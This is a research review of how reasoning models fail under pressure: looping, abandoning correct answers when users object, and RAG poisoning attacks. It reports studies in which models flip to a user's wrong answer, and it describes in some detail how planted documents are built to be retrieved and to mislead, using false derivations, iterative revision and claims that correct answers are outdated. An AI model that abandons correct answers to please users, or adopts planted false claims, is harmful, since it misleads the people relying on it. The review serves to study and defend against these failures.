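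Looping models repeat either digits or sentences. On problems chosen to cause loops, the 12 open reasoning models looped 15.4% to 62.0% of the time, and the models tested through commercial services looped 4.7% to 23.4% of the time. Repeated digits were common in all kinds of model. Repeated sentences appeared in 4.3% to 44.9% of the open reasoning models' attempts at these problems, but in no more than 2.9% of attempts by open models without reasoning training. On two other difficult benchmarks, no model looped on more than 10% of problems.

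A loop of sentences usually starts when the model can't solve the problem but keeps trying. It writes more and more sentences that begin with words such as "Wait" or "But", each starting another attempt. At first the content repeats while the wording still varies. One study sorted sentences into 200 groups according to the model's internal representation of them, and found that the sequence of groups began to cycle before the wording did.

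The model's attention then makes the cycle hard to escape. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, and these models attend mostly to the start of the text and the most recent tokens. Once the recent text is repetitive, the model predicts more repetition, which makes the recent text even more repetitive. Its uncertainty about the next token drops almost to zero, and its internal state becomes nearly identical from one cycle to the next.

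The paper describes this as generated text becoming a logical premise for its own recurrence. The comparison with begging the question is useful but shouldn't be taken literally, because the model may not be drawing any inference. When a model repeats zeros in a long division, they make another zero more likely without being a logical reason for it. The detailed analysis covers only two models, so the mechanism may differ in others.

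A detector that monitored a model's internal states provided further evidence that loops have detectable early signs. It gave a warning before 64% to 76% of sentence loops, depending on the model, and on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead. However, it also flagged 24% to 34% of traces that never looped. Loops are much rarer in ordinary use than in this test, so most of its warnings there would probably be false.

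The effect of model size is less clear. *Circular Reasoning* found no significant link between size and looping, whereas *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* found that larger models tend to loop less. In LoopBench's own figures, the looping rate fell from 62.0% at 7 billion parameters to 50.0% at 32 billion among Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, but stayed at around 30% among Qwen3 models.

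A model can also make a mistake closer to begging the question without repeating itself. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chenkang, Yu and colleagues describe traces in which the model commits to a wrong step early, keeps its later reasoning consistent with that step, and fails to correct it in later checks. On a selected set of mathematics problems, 89% of failures followed this pattern. A user's false claim could plausibly start such a trap if the model accepted it early in its trace, although the mistakes in that study were the model's own.

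## Whether longer reasoning protects a model

Longer reasoning may help a model keep a correct answer when a user objects, but it also creates more steps that the objection can affect. A reasoning model that answers that 97 is prime has probably written out the divisions by 2, 3, 5 and 7 first. When a user objects, it can recheck them, find no mistake and keep its answer. However, the model writes a new trace after each objection, and at any step it may start to treat a correct remainder as doubtful and build on that doubt. A long trace also puts more text between the original question and the final answer.

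Both views could be right, since having a trace may help even if making it longer does not.

### Nine reasoning models and one baseline

For *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight follow-ups in random order: "Are you sure?", a plain disagreement, a specific wrong answer, a complaint about lost trust, an insult, a claim of expertise, a claim that most people disagree, and feigned agreement that named a wrong answer.

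The researchers compared the nine models with GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long trace. Eight scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on position-weighted consistency. Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, ranged from 0.12 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.40 for Grok-4.1. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Claude 4.5 did not differ significantly from GPT-4o on this measure, and its average accuracy after the follow-ups was lower.

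This is good evidence that most of these models were steadier than GPT-4o, but weak evidence that reasoning was the cause. The only baseline was GPT-4o, an older model that differs from the others in many ways.

The reasoning models also differed greatly from one another. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts, and the times cover the first answer and all eight follow-ups.

| Model | Initially correct | Became wrong at least once | Share | Average time per question |
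|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 30 | 4.8% | 15 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 | 5.7% | 20 seconds |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 39 | 6.5% | 49 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 | 13.2% | 22 seconds |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 92 | 14.2% | 39 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 | 16.1% | 126 seconds |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 | 20.3% | 77 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 | 40.4% | 286 seconds |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 | 52.3% | 75 seconds |

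Claude 4.5 gave the most correct first answers. It wavered on more than half of them but usually returned to the correct answer, and after the last follow-up it was right on 86% of those questions.

Slower models tended to waver more. If running time reflects the length of reasoning, this is the opposite of what the anchoring view predicts. But running time also depends on the provider's speed and usage limits, so it may be a poor measure of reasoning length. Long reasoning could also be a result of instability, since a model that is already wavering may write more.

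### Five types of failure

The researchers sorted the failures into five types:

| Type | What came before the change | Cases | Share of labels | Cases per kind of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | "Are you sure?" or plain disagreement | 338 | 25% | 169 |
| Social conformity | Claimed expertise, claimed majority or false agreement | 337 | 25% | 112 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Complaint about lost trust, or insult | 278 | 21% | 139 |
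| Reasoning fatigue | Any follow-up; the answer kept changing or changed late | 239 | 18% | n/a |
| Suggestion hijacking | A specific wrong answer | 155 | 12% | 155 |

They report that self-doubt and social conformity account for half of all failures. However, four of the failure labels depend mainly on which message came before the change of answer. A model that changes its answer after an insult counts as emotionally susceptible, even if any other message would have had the same effect. Three kinds of follow-up count as social pressure and only one as suggestion, so the raw totals make suggestion look weaker than it was. Per kind of follow-up, suggestion caused almost as many changes as the two expressions of doubt.

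Reasoning fatigue also seems to be a second label for failures already counted under the other four types. For every model, those four counts add up exactly to the number of questions on which the model wavered, and the fatigue count equals the number of questions on which its answer switched between right and wrong at least three times. Counting each failure once leaves 1,108, of which self-doubt and social conformity make up 61%. The fatigue label therefore shows that some answers kept changing, but not that the model's reasoning got worse as the conversation went on.

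More than half of the 1,108 failures came from Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so the overall shares mostly reflect those two models. Grok-4.1 had a different weakness. It followed a suggested wrong answer in 44 of its 92 failures.

### Why confidence scores predicted so little

In this study, low confidence was of little use as a warning that an answer was wrong. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.07, which was not statistically significant. A correct answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

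The researchers, not the models, calculated these scores, using the probabilities that a model gave to each token in the phrase "The correct answer: B", or whichever letter it chose. They suggest that writing a long justification makes a model highly confident. This is plausible, because the trace has usually settled on a letter before the model writes its answer, so the model is almost certain to write that letter whether the trace is right or wrong.

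The formula also makes the scores look high. It takes the geometric mean of five probabilities, and four of them are for fixed wording the model was told to write. If the model is certain of that wording, a 50% probability for the letter gives a score of 87%. The average score of 93.5% would correspond to a letter probability of about 71%, and the lowest score of 75% would correspond to about 24%, roughly a random guess among four options.

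This helps explain why the scores cluster near the top, but not why they predict so poorly, since the calculation wouldn't change how the answers rank. The poor prediction may be partly due to a shortage of errors. The analysis covers 579 answers, which suggests that it used only GPT-5.1, a model that rarely went wrong. About 18 of the 193 least confident answers flipped, compared with 12 of the 193 most confident, and that difference could easily be chance.

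### Switching reasoning off in the same model

Running one model with and without reasoning is a fairer test than comparing different models. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, using eight similar follow-ups. On the general-knowledge questions from their earlier study, the flip rate was 12.0% with reasoning and 30.1% without. On harder questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, the rates were 17.5% and 37.1%. This is strong evidence that reasoning helps at least one model keep its correct answers.

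Reasoning can also help by letting a model find the answer in the first place. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), a user pushed a wrong answer to logic puzzles for three turns. When refuting that answer took several clues, Claude Sonnet 5 ended up adopting it in 19.2% of conversations with reasoning off, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 12.5%. With reasoning at maximum, neither model did.

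But the models had also become much better at the puzzles. Before any pressure, Luna solved 24.4% of them with reasoning off and 98.1% with it on. Even without reasoning, Claude gave in during only 1 of 80 conversations about puzzles it could reliably solve, compared with 13 of 24 about puzzles it couldn't. Reasoning therefore had very little capitulation to prevent on puzzles Claude could already solve, and most of the improvement came from puzzles for which the model had no good answer without reasoning.

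Longer reasoning doesn't protect every model. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, added a user's wrong suggestion to the question and asked six older models to answer either directly or step by step. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B otherwise got right, working step by step cut its agreement with the suggestion from 38.3% to 8.2%. Four other models also improved, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement rose from 8.1% to 17.2%.

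### A correct trace with a wrong answer

When Qwen3-32B did abandon a correct answer, its trace often still supported that answer. In one example, the model had correctly answered a question about where tonsil tissue is found, and the user asked only "Are you sure?". The new trace ruled out the alternatives and settled on the original answer again, but the reply gave a different one.

To find such cases, Li and colleagues had a judge model read each trace and report which option it supported, or that it reached no clear conclusion. The judge never saw the question or the correct answer, so it couldn't solve the problem itself and credit the trace with the solution. Combining its verdict with the model's actual answer gives four possibilities:

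| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace correct** | The model keeps its position | Only the answer gives way |
| **Trace wrong** | The answer is correct despite the trace | Both are wrong |

The main measure is how often the trace was still correct when the answer first became wrong. With reasoning on, this happened in 34 of 67 cases on general knowledge and 20 of 40 on MMLU-Pro, or about half. With reasoning off, any working is part of the ordinary reply, and the rates were 12.8% and 14.6%.

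The researchers conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch between trace and answer, but the increase was small in absolute terms. On general knowledge, cases in which the answer flipped but the trace did not rose from about 4% to 6% of the answers tested, while other flips fell from about 26% to 6%. The mismatch became a large share of the failures mainly because reasoning prevented so many of the others.

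The judge might have misread some traces, so GPT-4o checked 100 of the mismatches. It chose the same option as the first judge in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and chose a different option in one. Both judges read at most 6,000 characters of each trace. If this limit cut off the end of a long trace, both could have missed a late change of answer.

Another check makes that less likely to be the main explanation. Just after the trace, before the model gave a letter, the correct letter was the most probable in 84% of the mismatches examined, and its average probability was 82%. Chance may account for some of these failures, because a model that picks tokens partly at random will still choose another letter about one time in five when the correct one has an 82% probability. But the failures occurred mostly when the user had named a wrong letter, which chance alone wouldn't explain.

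Results for other models are suggestive but rest on few cases. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes a separate trace, had a correct trace in 21 of 31 first flips across the two question sets. Gemma 4 31B, which wrote its steps in the reply, had correct working in only 6 of 30. On school arithmetic, Qwen3-32B's trace was correct in 8 of 25 first flips. The answer to an arithmetic problem is normally the last line of the working, so the working and the answer are less likely to differ.

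*Talked Out of the Truth* found far fewer mismatches between trace and answer in its five multimodal models. The rates of concession to the user in traces and in answers differed by an average of only 1.39 percentage points in single-turn tests and 0.77 in multi-turn tests. The two studies define a failed trace differently. The judges in the multimodal study looked for any sign of concession to the user, whereas Li and colleagues' judge looked only at the trace's conclusion. A trace that wavers and then recovers would therefore count as failed only in the multimodal study.

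In the multimodal study, researchers also replaced a model's trace with the correct one it had written before the user objected. They left the objection in place and had the model give only a final answer. This restored 79.2% of the correct answers on mathematics problems with figures but only 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images. The answer therefore usually followed the trace on the mathematics problems, but most of the pathology answers stayed wrong despite a correct trace.

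It is therefore risky to read a trace as an explanation of an answer given under pressure. Someone who checked only the trace in the tonsil example would think the model had held firm. A trace can also hide the user's influence. Feng and colleagues found traces in which the model reached the user's answer through calculation errors, invented facts or one-sided arguments, without mentioning a wish to agree. In the three small open models they examined internally, the reasoning rarely corrected the user's answer explicitly, even when it moved the model away from that answer.

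### Longer traces and distracting text

In September 2026, a study varied how much a model could reason instead of only switching reasoning on or off. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, set limits of 0, 2,048 and 4,096 reasoning tokens. Nobody disputed the models' answers. The researchers instead added an irrelevant sentence to each problem, or wrapped it in a story about a child asking a grandparent for homework help. They measured the damage as

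loss rate = (accuracy on the original − accuracy with the added text) ÷ accuracy on the original

The table shows accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with loss rates in brackets.

| Model | Token limit | Original | With irrelevant sentence | With family story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 20.8% | 18.8% (10%) | 14.2% (32%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,048 | 24.6% | 20.4% (17%) | 15.4% (37%) |
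| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 31.7% | 25.0% (21%) | 19.2% (39%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 31.7% | 29.6% (7%) | 28.8% (9%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,048 | 40.0% | 35.4% (11%) | 31.7% (21%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,096 | 49.2% | 43.3% (12%) | 32.9% (33%) |

The loss rate rose with the limit in every case, and Wu and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more fragile. But accuracy with the added text rose too, although the story removed most of the gain for Qwen3-14B. On a set of logic questions, though, that model's accuracy with the irrelevant sentence fell from 79.6% to 73.3% when the limit doubled. It was still well above the 55.2% it scored without reasoning.

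Wu and colleagues attribute the growing losses to what they call attention dilution. A model's attention weights always add up to 1, so the question and the trace share them. If a question is 100 tokens long and the model attends equally to every token, the question gets half of the attention after a trace of 100 tokens and about 2.4% after a trace of 4,000. The method these models use to track word order can also weaken attention to distant tokens.

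The researchers measured less attention to the input as traces grew, and repeating the input after the trace recovered about three points of accuracy. Dilution is therefore a plausible cause, although real models don't attend equally to every token and a trace often restates the important parts of the question. Another plausible cause is that the problems a model solves only with extra reasoning are probably its hardest, so they may be the easiest to disrupt. Dealing with the story also uses up tokens that the model needs for the mathematics.

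The effect of dilution in an argument is also unclear. A user's objection is part of the input, so a long trace would draw attention away from it as well as from the question.

### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the results measure different things. Qwen3-32B kept more of its correct answers with reasoning on, while Wu and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps a model ignore distractions. Neither result shows whether a longer reasoning trace protects a correct answer from a user who disputes it.

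Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, comes closer to testing that. He told three small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the maximum length of their replies, with their separate reasoning mode off. When he raised the limit from 96 or 256 tokens to 1,024, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose by 6 to 31 percentage points. The share of correct answers they abandoned changed by −0.4 to +5.2 points. The higher limit therefore helped the models fix mistakes but did not protect their correct answers. *Talked Out of the Truth* likewise found no consistent link between the length of a reasoning trace and giving way.

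The task also matters, because a model can recheck a division but has less to work through when judging whether a hotel review is fake. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, used the hotel review task to compare three older reasoning models with three others from the same companies. When a user contradicted them, the reasoning models abandoned a correct judgement in 17.3% of trials and the others in 21.5%, but the difference was not significant.

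Those percentages count every trial, including those a model got wrong at the start. As a share of initially correct judgements, the rates are about 27% and 39%, which makes the reasoning models look better. Guessing may explain part of that gap, because the other models were initially right only 55.5% of the time, barely above chance.

When a question has no correct answer, the effect of reasoning seems to depend on the model. In Yang and colleagues' conversations about personal choices, maximum reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of the user's preference from 44.2% to 25.2%, but left GPT-5.6 Luna's at around 90%. The flat denials that Zhu and colleagues tested cut the average accuracy of three reasoning models by 25 to 29 percentage points, but they didn't test the models with reasoning off, so their results don't establish whether reasoning made the models more or less vulnerable.

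Token limits are also a poor measure of how much a model reasons. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave GPT-5.1 limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and it used an average of 116 to 118 at each limit. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls. Kraishan therefore compared the models by the tokens they used, and found that more reasoning didn't reliably make them less sensitive to irrelevant features of a question. A direct test of whether longer reasoning protects a model would also need to record the tokens used, and to have a user dispute answers that the model could reliably give beforehand.

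## Poisoning retrieved documents with false claims

A planted document reaches the model before it answers, as part of the material the system instructs it to use. The attacker therefore doesn't have to make the model abandon an earlier answer, as a user who disputes one does.

### Where a planted document acts

A RAG system searches a collection of documents, which may come from Wikipedia, the wider web or a company's own files. An attacker can add a false document by editing a Wikipedia page, publishing a website or, as an insider, uploading a file. When a user asks a question, a program called a retriever converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The retriever has already converted every document the same way, so it scores each one by how closely its embedding matches the question's. It then passes the highest-scoring documents, often five, to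 the language model along with the question.

The model sees a planted document only if the retriever selects it. A selected document takes one of the few available places in the ranking, perhaps from an accurate document, and gives the model evidence for a false answer.

### Two conditions for a successful attack

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) designed an attack to succeed at both points. Earlier researchers had planted strings of random characters that retrievers ranked highly, but the strings couldn't steer a model towards a chosen answer. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, credits *PoisonedRAG* with the first systematic demonstration of this kind of poisoning in systems built on large language models.

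The attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, then plants text that must meet two conditions. The retriever must rank the text among the documents it passes to the model (the retrieval condition), and the text must lead the model to the false answer (the generation condition). A text that only repeats the question would rank highly but wouldn't give the model the false answer, while a persuasive false article might not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. PoisonedRAG therefore gives each text one part that resembles the question and another that states the false answer as fact. The attacker doesn't need access to the retriever, the model or the rest of the collection.

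For a single planted document, the two conditions combine by multiplication:

attack success rate = share of questions for which the document is retrieved × share of those on which it misleads the model

Suppose an attacker plants one document for each of 100 questions. The retriever returns 80 of them, and the model adopts the false answer in 60 of those 80 cases (75%). The attack success rate is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Perfectly persuasive documents would raise it only to 80%. If the retriever returned 10 of the 100 documents, the same 75% adoption rate would give a success rate of 7.5%.

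Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 test questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Texts that only repeated the question were always retrieved but succeeded 3% of the time. Texts optimised only to influence the model were never retrieved and succeeded 2% of the time. However, the part of the planted texts that gave the false answer still succeeded on its own for 69% of these questions, and for 100% in another set, HotpotQA. A false article about a subject often resembles questions about it anyway, so an attacker may get it retrieved without trying.

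In the experiment behind the 97% figure, the model read five documents per question, and on average 96% of them were planted, so it usually saw little or no accurate material. The experiment shows that a model will follow false documents that agree with one another, but not that it prefers a false document to a true one. The automatic scoring counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained the false answer. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

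### Why more correct documents help

The effect of accurate documents is clearer in a later benchmark. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on five question sets, with GPT-4o-mini answering from five retrieved documents. Seven attacks are meant to produce a wrong answer chosen by the attacker, and six are meant to produce a refusal. Some are prompt injections because they plant instructions. Most of the 13 attacks worked well on the original question sets.

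PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions, far below the 97% originally reported. Much of the difference seems to come from the model that wrote the false texts. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead of GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose to 84%. The attack may therefore become more effective as attackers' models improve.

Zhang and colleagues then made two expanded versions of each question set, adding 5 correct texts per question to the collection in one and 30 in the other. The table shows attack success rates for PoisonedRAG and for CorruptRAG-AK, which is designed to make each planted text effective on its own. CorruptRAG-AK held up best on the expanded sets.

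| Question set | PoisonedRAG: original, +5, +30 (%) | CorruptRAG-AK: original, +5, +30 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62, 11, 3 | 88, 50, 20 |
| HotpotQA | 81, 20, 5 | 99, 47, 12 |
| MS-MARCO | 81, 30, 8 | 96, 66, 44 |
| BoolQ | 65, 35, 11 | 91, 48, 18 |
| SQuAD | 91, 21, 4 | 96, 65, 33 |

Part of the fall occurs because the planted and correct texts compete for places among the retrieved texts. If the attacker plants five texts and the retriever can't tell them from the added correct ones, the planted texts should fill about half of the places when five correct texts are added, and about 14% when 30 are added. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the benchmark's retrieval score fell from 0.96 on the original set to 0.48 with five added texts and 0.19 with 30, close to these predictions.

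With five correct texts added, the retrieval score halved but the success rate fell by more than four fifths, so competition alone can't explain the fall in success. The model seems to have favoured the correct answer when the retrieved texts supported both answers, perhaps because the correct one also matched what it had learned in training. Retrieving more documents from the expanded collections brought in more planted texts but didn't make most attacks more successful.

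The expanded sets probably exaggerate how well an ordinary collection protects against poisoning. GPT-4o-mini wrote the extra texts for the questions under attack, and the researchers made them closely resemble those questions, much as an attacker would. Dozens of accurate pages may support a well-known fact, but only one or two may cover a small company or a rare disease.

Even 30 correct texts didn't remove the damage. CorruptRAG-AK reduced accuracy on the largest version of Natural Questions from 98% to 74%. The seven defences in the benchmark gave only partial protection or reduced accuracy. All ten answering models were vulnerable, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly the most resistant.

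The attacks were also less effective in multi-turn conversations. The system rewrote the user's last message before searching, so its search no longer matched the question the attacker had prepared for.

Newer attacks try to discredit the correct documents as well as compete with them. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses a single passage that presents the correct answer as outdated, describes a chain of events that supposedly changed it, and presents the false answer as the current consensus of several authorities. A model misled by this passage can treat the accurate documents as old rather than wrong, which resolves the contradiction between the sources. But the claimed consensus comes from one passage, so it should count as only one source.

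### False health information

Some false documents do much more damage than others. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain*, gave models documents about whether medical treatments work. In their main experiment, they skipped retrieval and supplied one document at a time, so the experiment tests only the generation condition. The questions covered 22 claims about COVID-19 and 27 about general health, such as whether duct tape removes warts.

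The table shows the percentage of replies that took the correct position when the question was worded neutrally. People wrote the documents in the second and third rows, and a language model wrote the false documents in the rows below.

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
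| Accurate | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Paraphrase of a harmful document | 62.9 | 57.7 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| Harmful document in a new style | 60.7 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Accurate document with its facts reversed | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| Modelled on harmful documents about other questions | 20.5 | 25.3 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
| Modelled on harmful documents about the same question | 6.1 | 6.5 | 39.9 | 59.1 |
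| Written from scratch to support a wrong answer | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

Documents written from scratch did the most harm. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that these documents were more fluent and confident because the writer didn't have to work around an existing text. The documents may also have answered the question more directly, whereas a real web page might mention the treatment only in passing. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Some replies scored as failures may have been vague rather than false, since a reply counted as correct only if it took the right position.

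Models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better, perhaps because developers had trained them more carefully on that subject. The study didn't test the effect of training, and the result could also come from differences between the two sets' questions and documents.

Adding an accurate document greatly improved GPT-4.1's accuracy but didn't undo the damage from a false one. On general health questions where the user's wording leaned towards the correct answer, a false document written from scratch left only 1.7% of replies correct. An accurate document raised this to 39.1% when placed before the false one and 45.0% when placed after it, still less than half of the 92.5% that GPT-4.1 scored with no documents. The paper's conclusion that accurate evidence can preserve robustness is therefore too optimistic for the most harmful documents.

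The proportion of accurate to false passages mattered more than their order. When eight of the ten retrieved passages were accurate, GPT-4.1 was right almost every time. When two were accurate and eight came from false documents written from scratch, it was right on about 4% of general health questions, even with favourable wording.

The researchers also used a ranking program to choose ten passages from all the documents. False passages produced by a language model made up about 94% of those chosen for general health questions, and accuracy with neutral wording fell to 13.0%. However, such documents already made up about 77% of that collection. The result shows what happens after an attacker has flooded a collection, but gives little indication of how effective a few planted documents would be.

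### False claims with a derivation

Reasoning models have an advantage against a bare false claim because they can compare the retrieved documents and check whether each one supports its conclusion. If a page contains only the claim that 97 = 7 × 13, the model can see that the claim is unsupported and do the multiplication itself. An attacker might add false working: 7 × 10 = 70, 7 × 3 = 27, so 7 × 13 = 97. A careful model would notice that 7 × 3 is 21. But if the false steps are about who succeeded whom as head of a company, the model may have nothing to recalculate.

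*Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* tested documents that present a false answer as the result of a chain of reasoning. *AdversarialCoT*, by the same group, let the attacker revise the document up to three times after seeing the system's response. Both papers compared Qwen2.5-7B with a reasoning model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The table shows attack success rates on 100 questions.

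| Planted document | Ordinary model (%) | Reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False answer in one sentence | 32 | 24 |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 34 | 25 |
| Instruction to disregard the other documents | 65 | 32 |
| PoisonedRAG text | 58 | 51 |
| False answer with a derivation (2025) | 56 | 61 |
| Derivation with revisions (2026) | 72 | 74 |

The reasoning model's clearest advantage was against the instruction to disregard other documents. It also did 7 or 8 points better against the two kinds of false claim without a derivation. With only 100 questions, differences of that size could easily be due to chance, so the comparison is only weak evidence that reasoning protects against such claims.

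Adding a derivation removed the advantage. The researchers suggest that the reasoning model treats the document as its own earlier reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the derivation's invented details look like evidence. Presenting the same details in an ordinary article would help to distinguish between these explanations.

A derivation also makes a document harder to retrieve, because much of its text has little to do with the question. In the 2026 experiment, the retriever returned 74% of the unrevised documents, compared with 99% of the PoisonedRAG texts. The reasoning model followed 75.7% of the retrieved documents, for an overall success rate of 56%. After revision, the retrieval rate rose to 91% and the share of retrieved documents that the model followed rose to 81.3%, which raised overall success to 74%. Only the derivation attack received these revisions, so it is fairer to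 compare its unrevised 56% with PoisonedRAG's 51%, which is a small difference.

Revision mattered even more against larger models. Against Qwen3, it raised the success rate from 34–47%, depending on the question set, to 71–80%. GLM4.5 was more resistant, but the revised documents still misled it on at least half of the questions. The attacker had to see the system's reasoning and retrieved documents and then replace the planted text, which many real attackers couldn't do. Documents revised against one model also usually worked less well on others.

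### Five models given the same errors

In *RAGSTRESS* (October 2026), Yang, Ma and Du tested how models cope with errors that might build up in a collection without any attacker. They turned multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects into short reference articles and produced faulty versions of each. Some replaced the right answer with a wrong one, while others kept the right answer but added a statement contradicting it. The rest contained mistyped numbers or irrelevant text. In most conditions, the retriever could return only one kind of document.

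The table shows accuracy on 700 questions. The last column is for a collection containing every version.

| Model | No documents (%) | Correct (%) | Wrong answer (%) | Contradiction (%) | All versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 81.6 |
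| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 74.7 |

The correct articles stated which option was right, so the near-perfect scores in the second column of figures mainly show that models can find and copy an answer. Because models also relied on documents that gave a wrong answer, their accuracy with these was 25 to 71 percentage points lower than with correct documents, and every model did worse than it had with no documents. Irrelevant text lowered each model's accuracy by at most 5 points on average, and mistyped numbers by at most 10.

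How much a model knew on its own was a poor guide to how well it resisted false documents. Without documents, Qwen3-32B beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points, but it scored about 45 points lower when the documents gave wrong answers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell to 50.4%, so reasoning training alone is not enough protection. A Claude model wrote all the faulty documents, which might have affected how the two Claude models responded to them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this.

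In four of the five models, moderately assertive contradictions lowered scores more than either hedged or bold ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% with the moderate versions and about 56% with the hedged or bold ones. A language model wrote all three versions and nobody checked them, so the pattern may reflect how it wrote them.

Accuracy recovered when the collection contained every version, although about 79% of the retrieved documents were faulty. The recovery was less impressive than that figure suggests, because seven of the 13 versions of each article supported only the correct option (the original, three with mistyped numbers and three with irrelevant text). Three gave only a wrong answer, and three gave both. As in the 2025 benchmark with added correct texts, the models could usually find evidence for the right answer.

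## Planting doubt and contradiction in retrieved documents

An attacker can introduce doubt and contradiction through a planted document as well as through a user message. For example, the attacker can write on a web page that nobody really knows whether 97 is prime, or deny the correct answer before the model gives it.

How an argument reaches a model affects how seriously the model should take it. A committed sceptic would express general doubt whatever the facts, so that doubt is no evidence. But a reference page is more likely to describe the records of someone's birth date as conflicting if they really do conflict. Planted doubt of this kind is a false claim about the evidence, and believing it gives a model some reason to be cautious.

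### Hesitant and overconfident documents

Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, tested whether a document's tone changes how an agent reasons. They had a language model rewrite documents in one of two styles without changing the names, dates or other facts. The hesitant style presents the information as incomplete and in need of checking, and the overconfident style presents it as beyond question. The agent received five documents per question, one of them rewritten.

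The experiments used three agent designs. ReAct alternates between thinking and searching, Reflexion also criticises its own work, and Tree of Thoughts scores several possible next steps before choosing one. GPT-4.1 received the hesitant documents with HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one page. Qwen3-32B received the overconfident documents with claims to verify from the FEVER dataset.

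| Agent design | Hesitant: accuracy (%) | Hesitant: tokens | Overconfident: accuracy (%) | Overconfident: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 84 → 83 | 2,100 → 4,300 | 72 → 55 | 1,800 → 1,600 |
| Reflexion | 87 → 85 | 4,500 → 13,100 | 75 → 58 | 3,200 → 2,900 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 89 → 88 | 15,200 → 32,400 | 78 → 62 | 11,500 → 10,800 |

A single document written in a hesitant style at least doubled the tokens used but barely changed the answers. Reflexion had the largest proportional increase, perhaps because its self-criticism step treated the hesitancy as a sign that its answer needed more work. A document written in an overconfident style lowered accuracy by 16 or 17 points and slightly shortened the reasoning. For comparison, Zhou and Wang planted a document containing an explicit instruction for the agent to be extremely cautious. In all three designs, this increased token use less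 than the hesitant style did.

Zhou and Wang conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to hesitancy because they are better at imitating the tone of what they read. Their main results don't support this, since they tested each style on only one model. Their evidence for imitation is also weak. They counted the confident and hedging words in the agent's own reasoning and tracked the share that were confident, but they illustrate this with a single failed run and report that the share fell below zero, which is impossible unless they rescaled it.

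The agent may instead have believed what the document said. Both published examples change more than the tone. The hesitant one questions the records behind a film director's birth date, and the overconfident one tells the reader where the answer lies. An agent that reads that records are poor has good reason to look for a second source, but not to repeat the same search. Testing a neutral rewrite of the same length would have helped to show how much of the effect came from the style. The abstract also mentions up to 4.4 times as many reasoning steps, but the largest increase in the main results is nearly threefold and is measured in tokens rather than steps.

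### Vague answers instead of refusals

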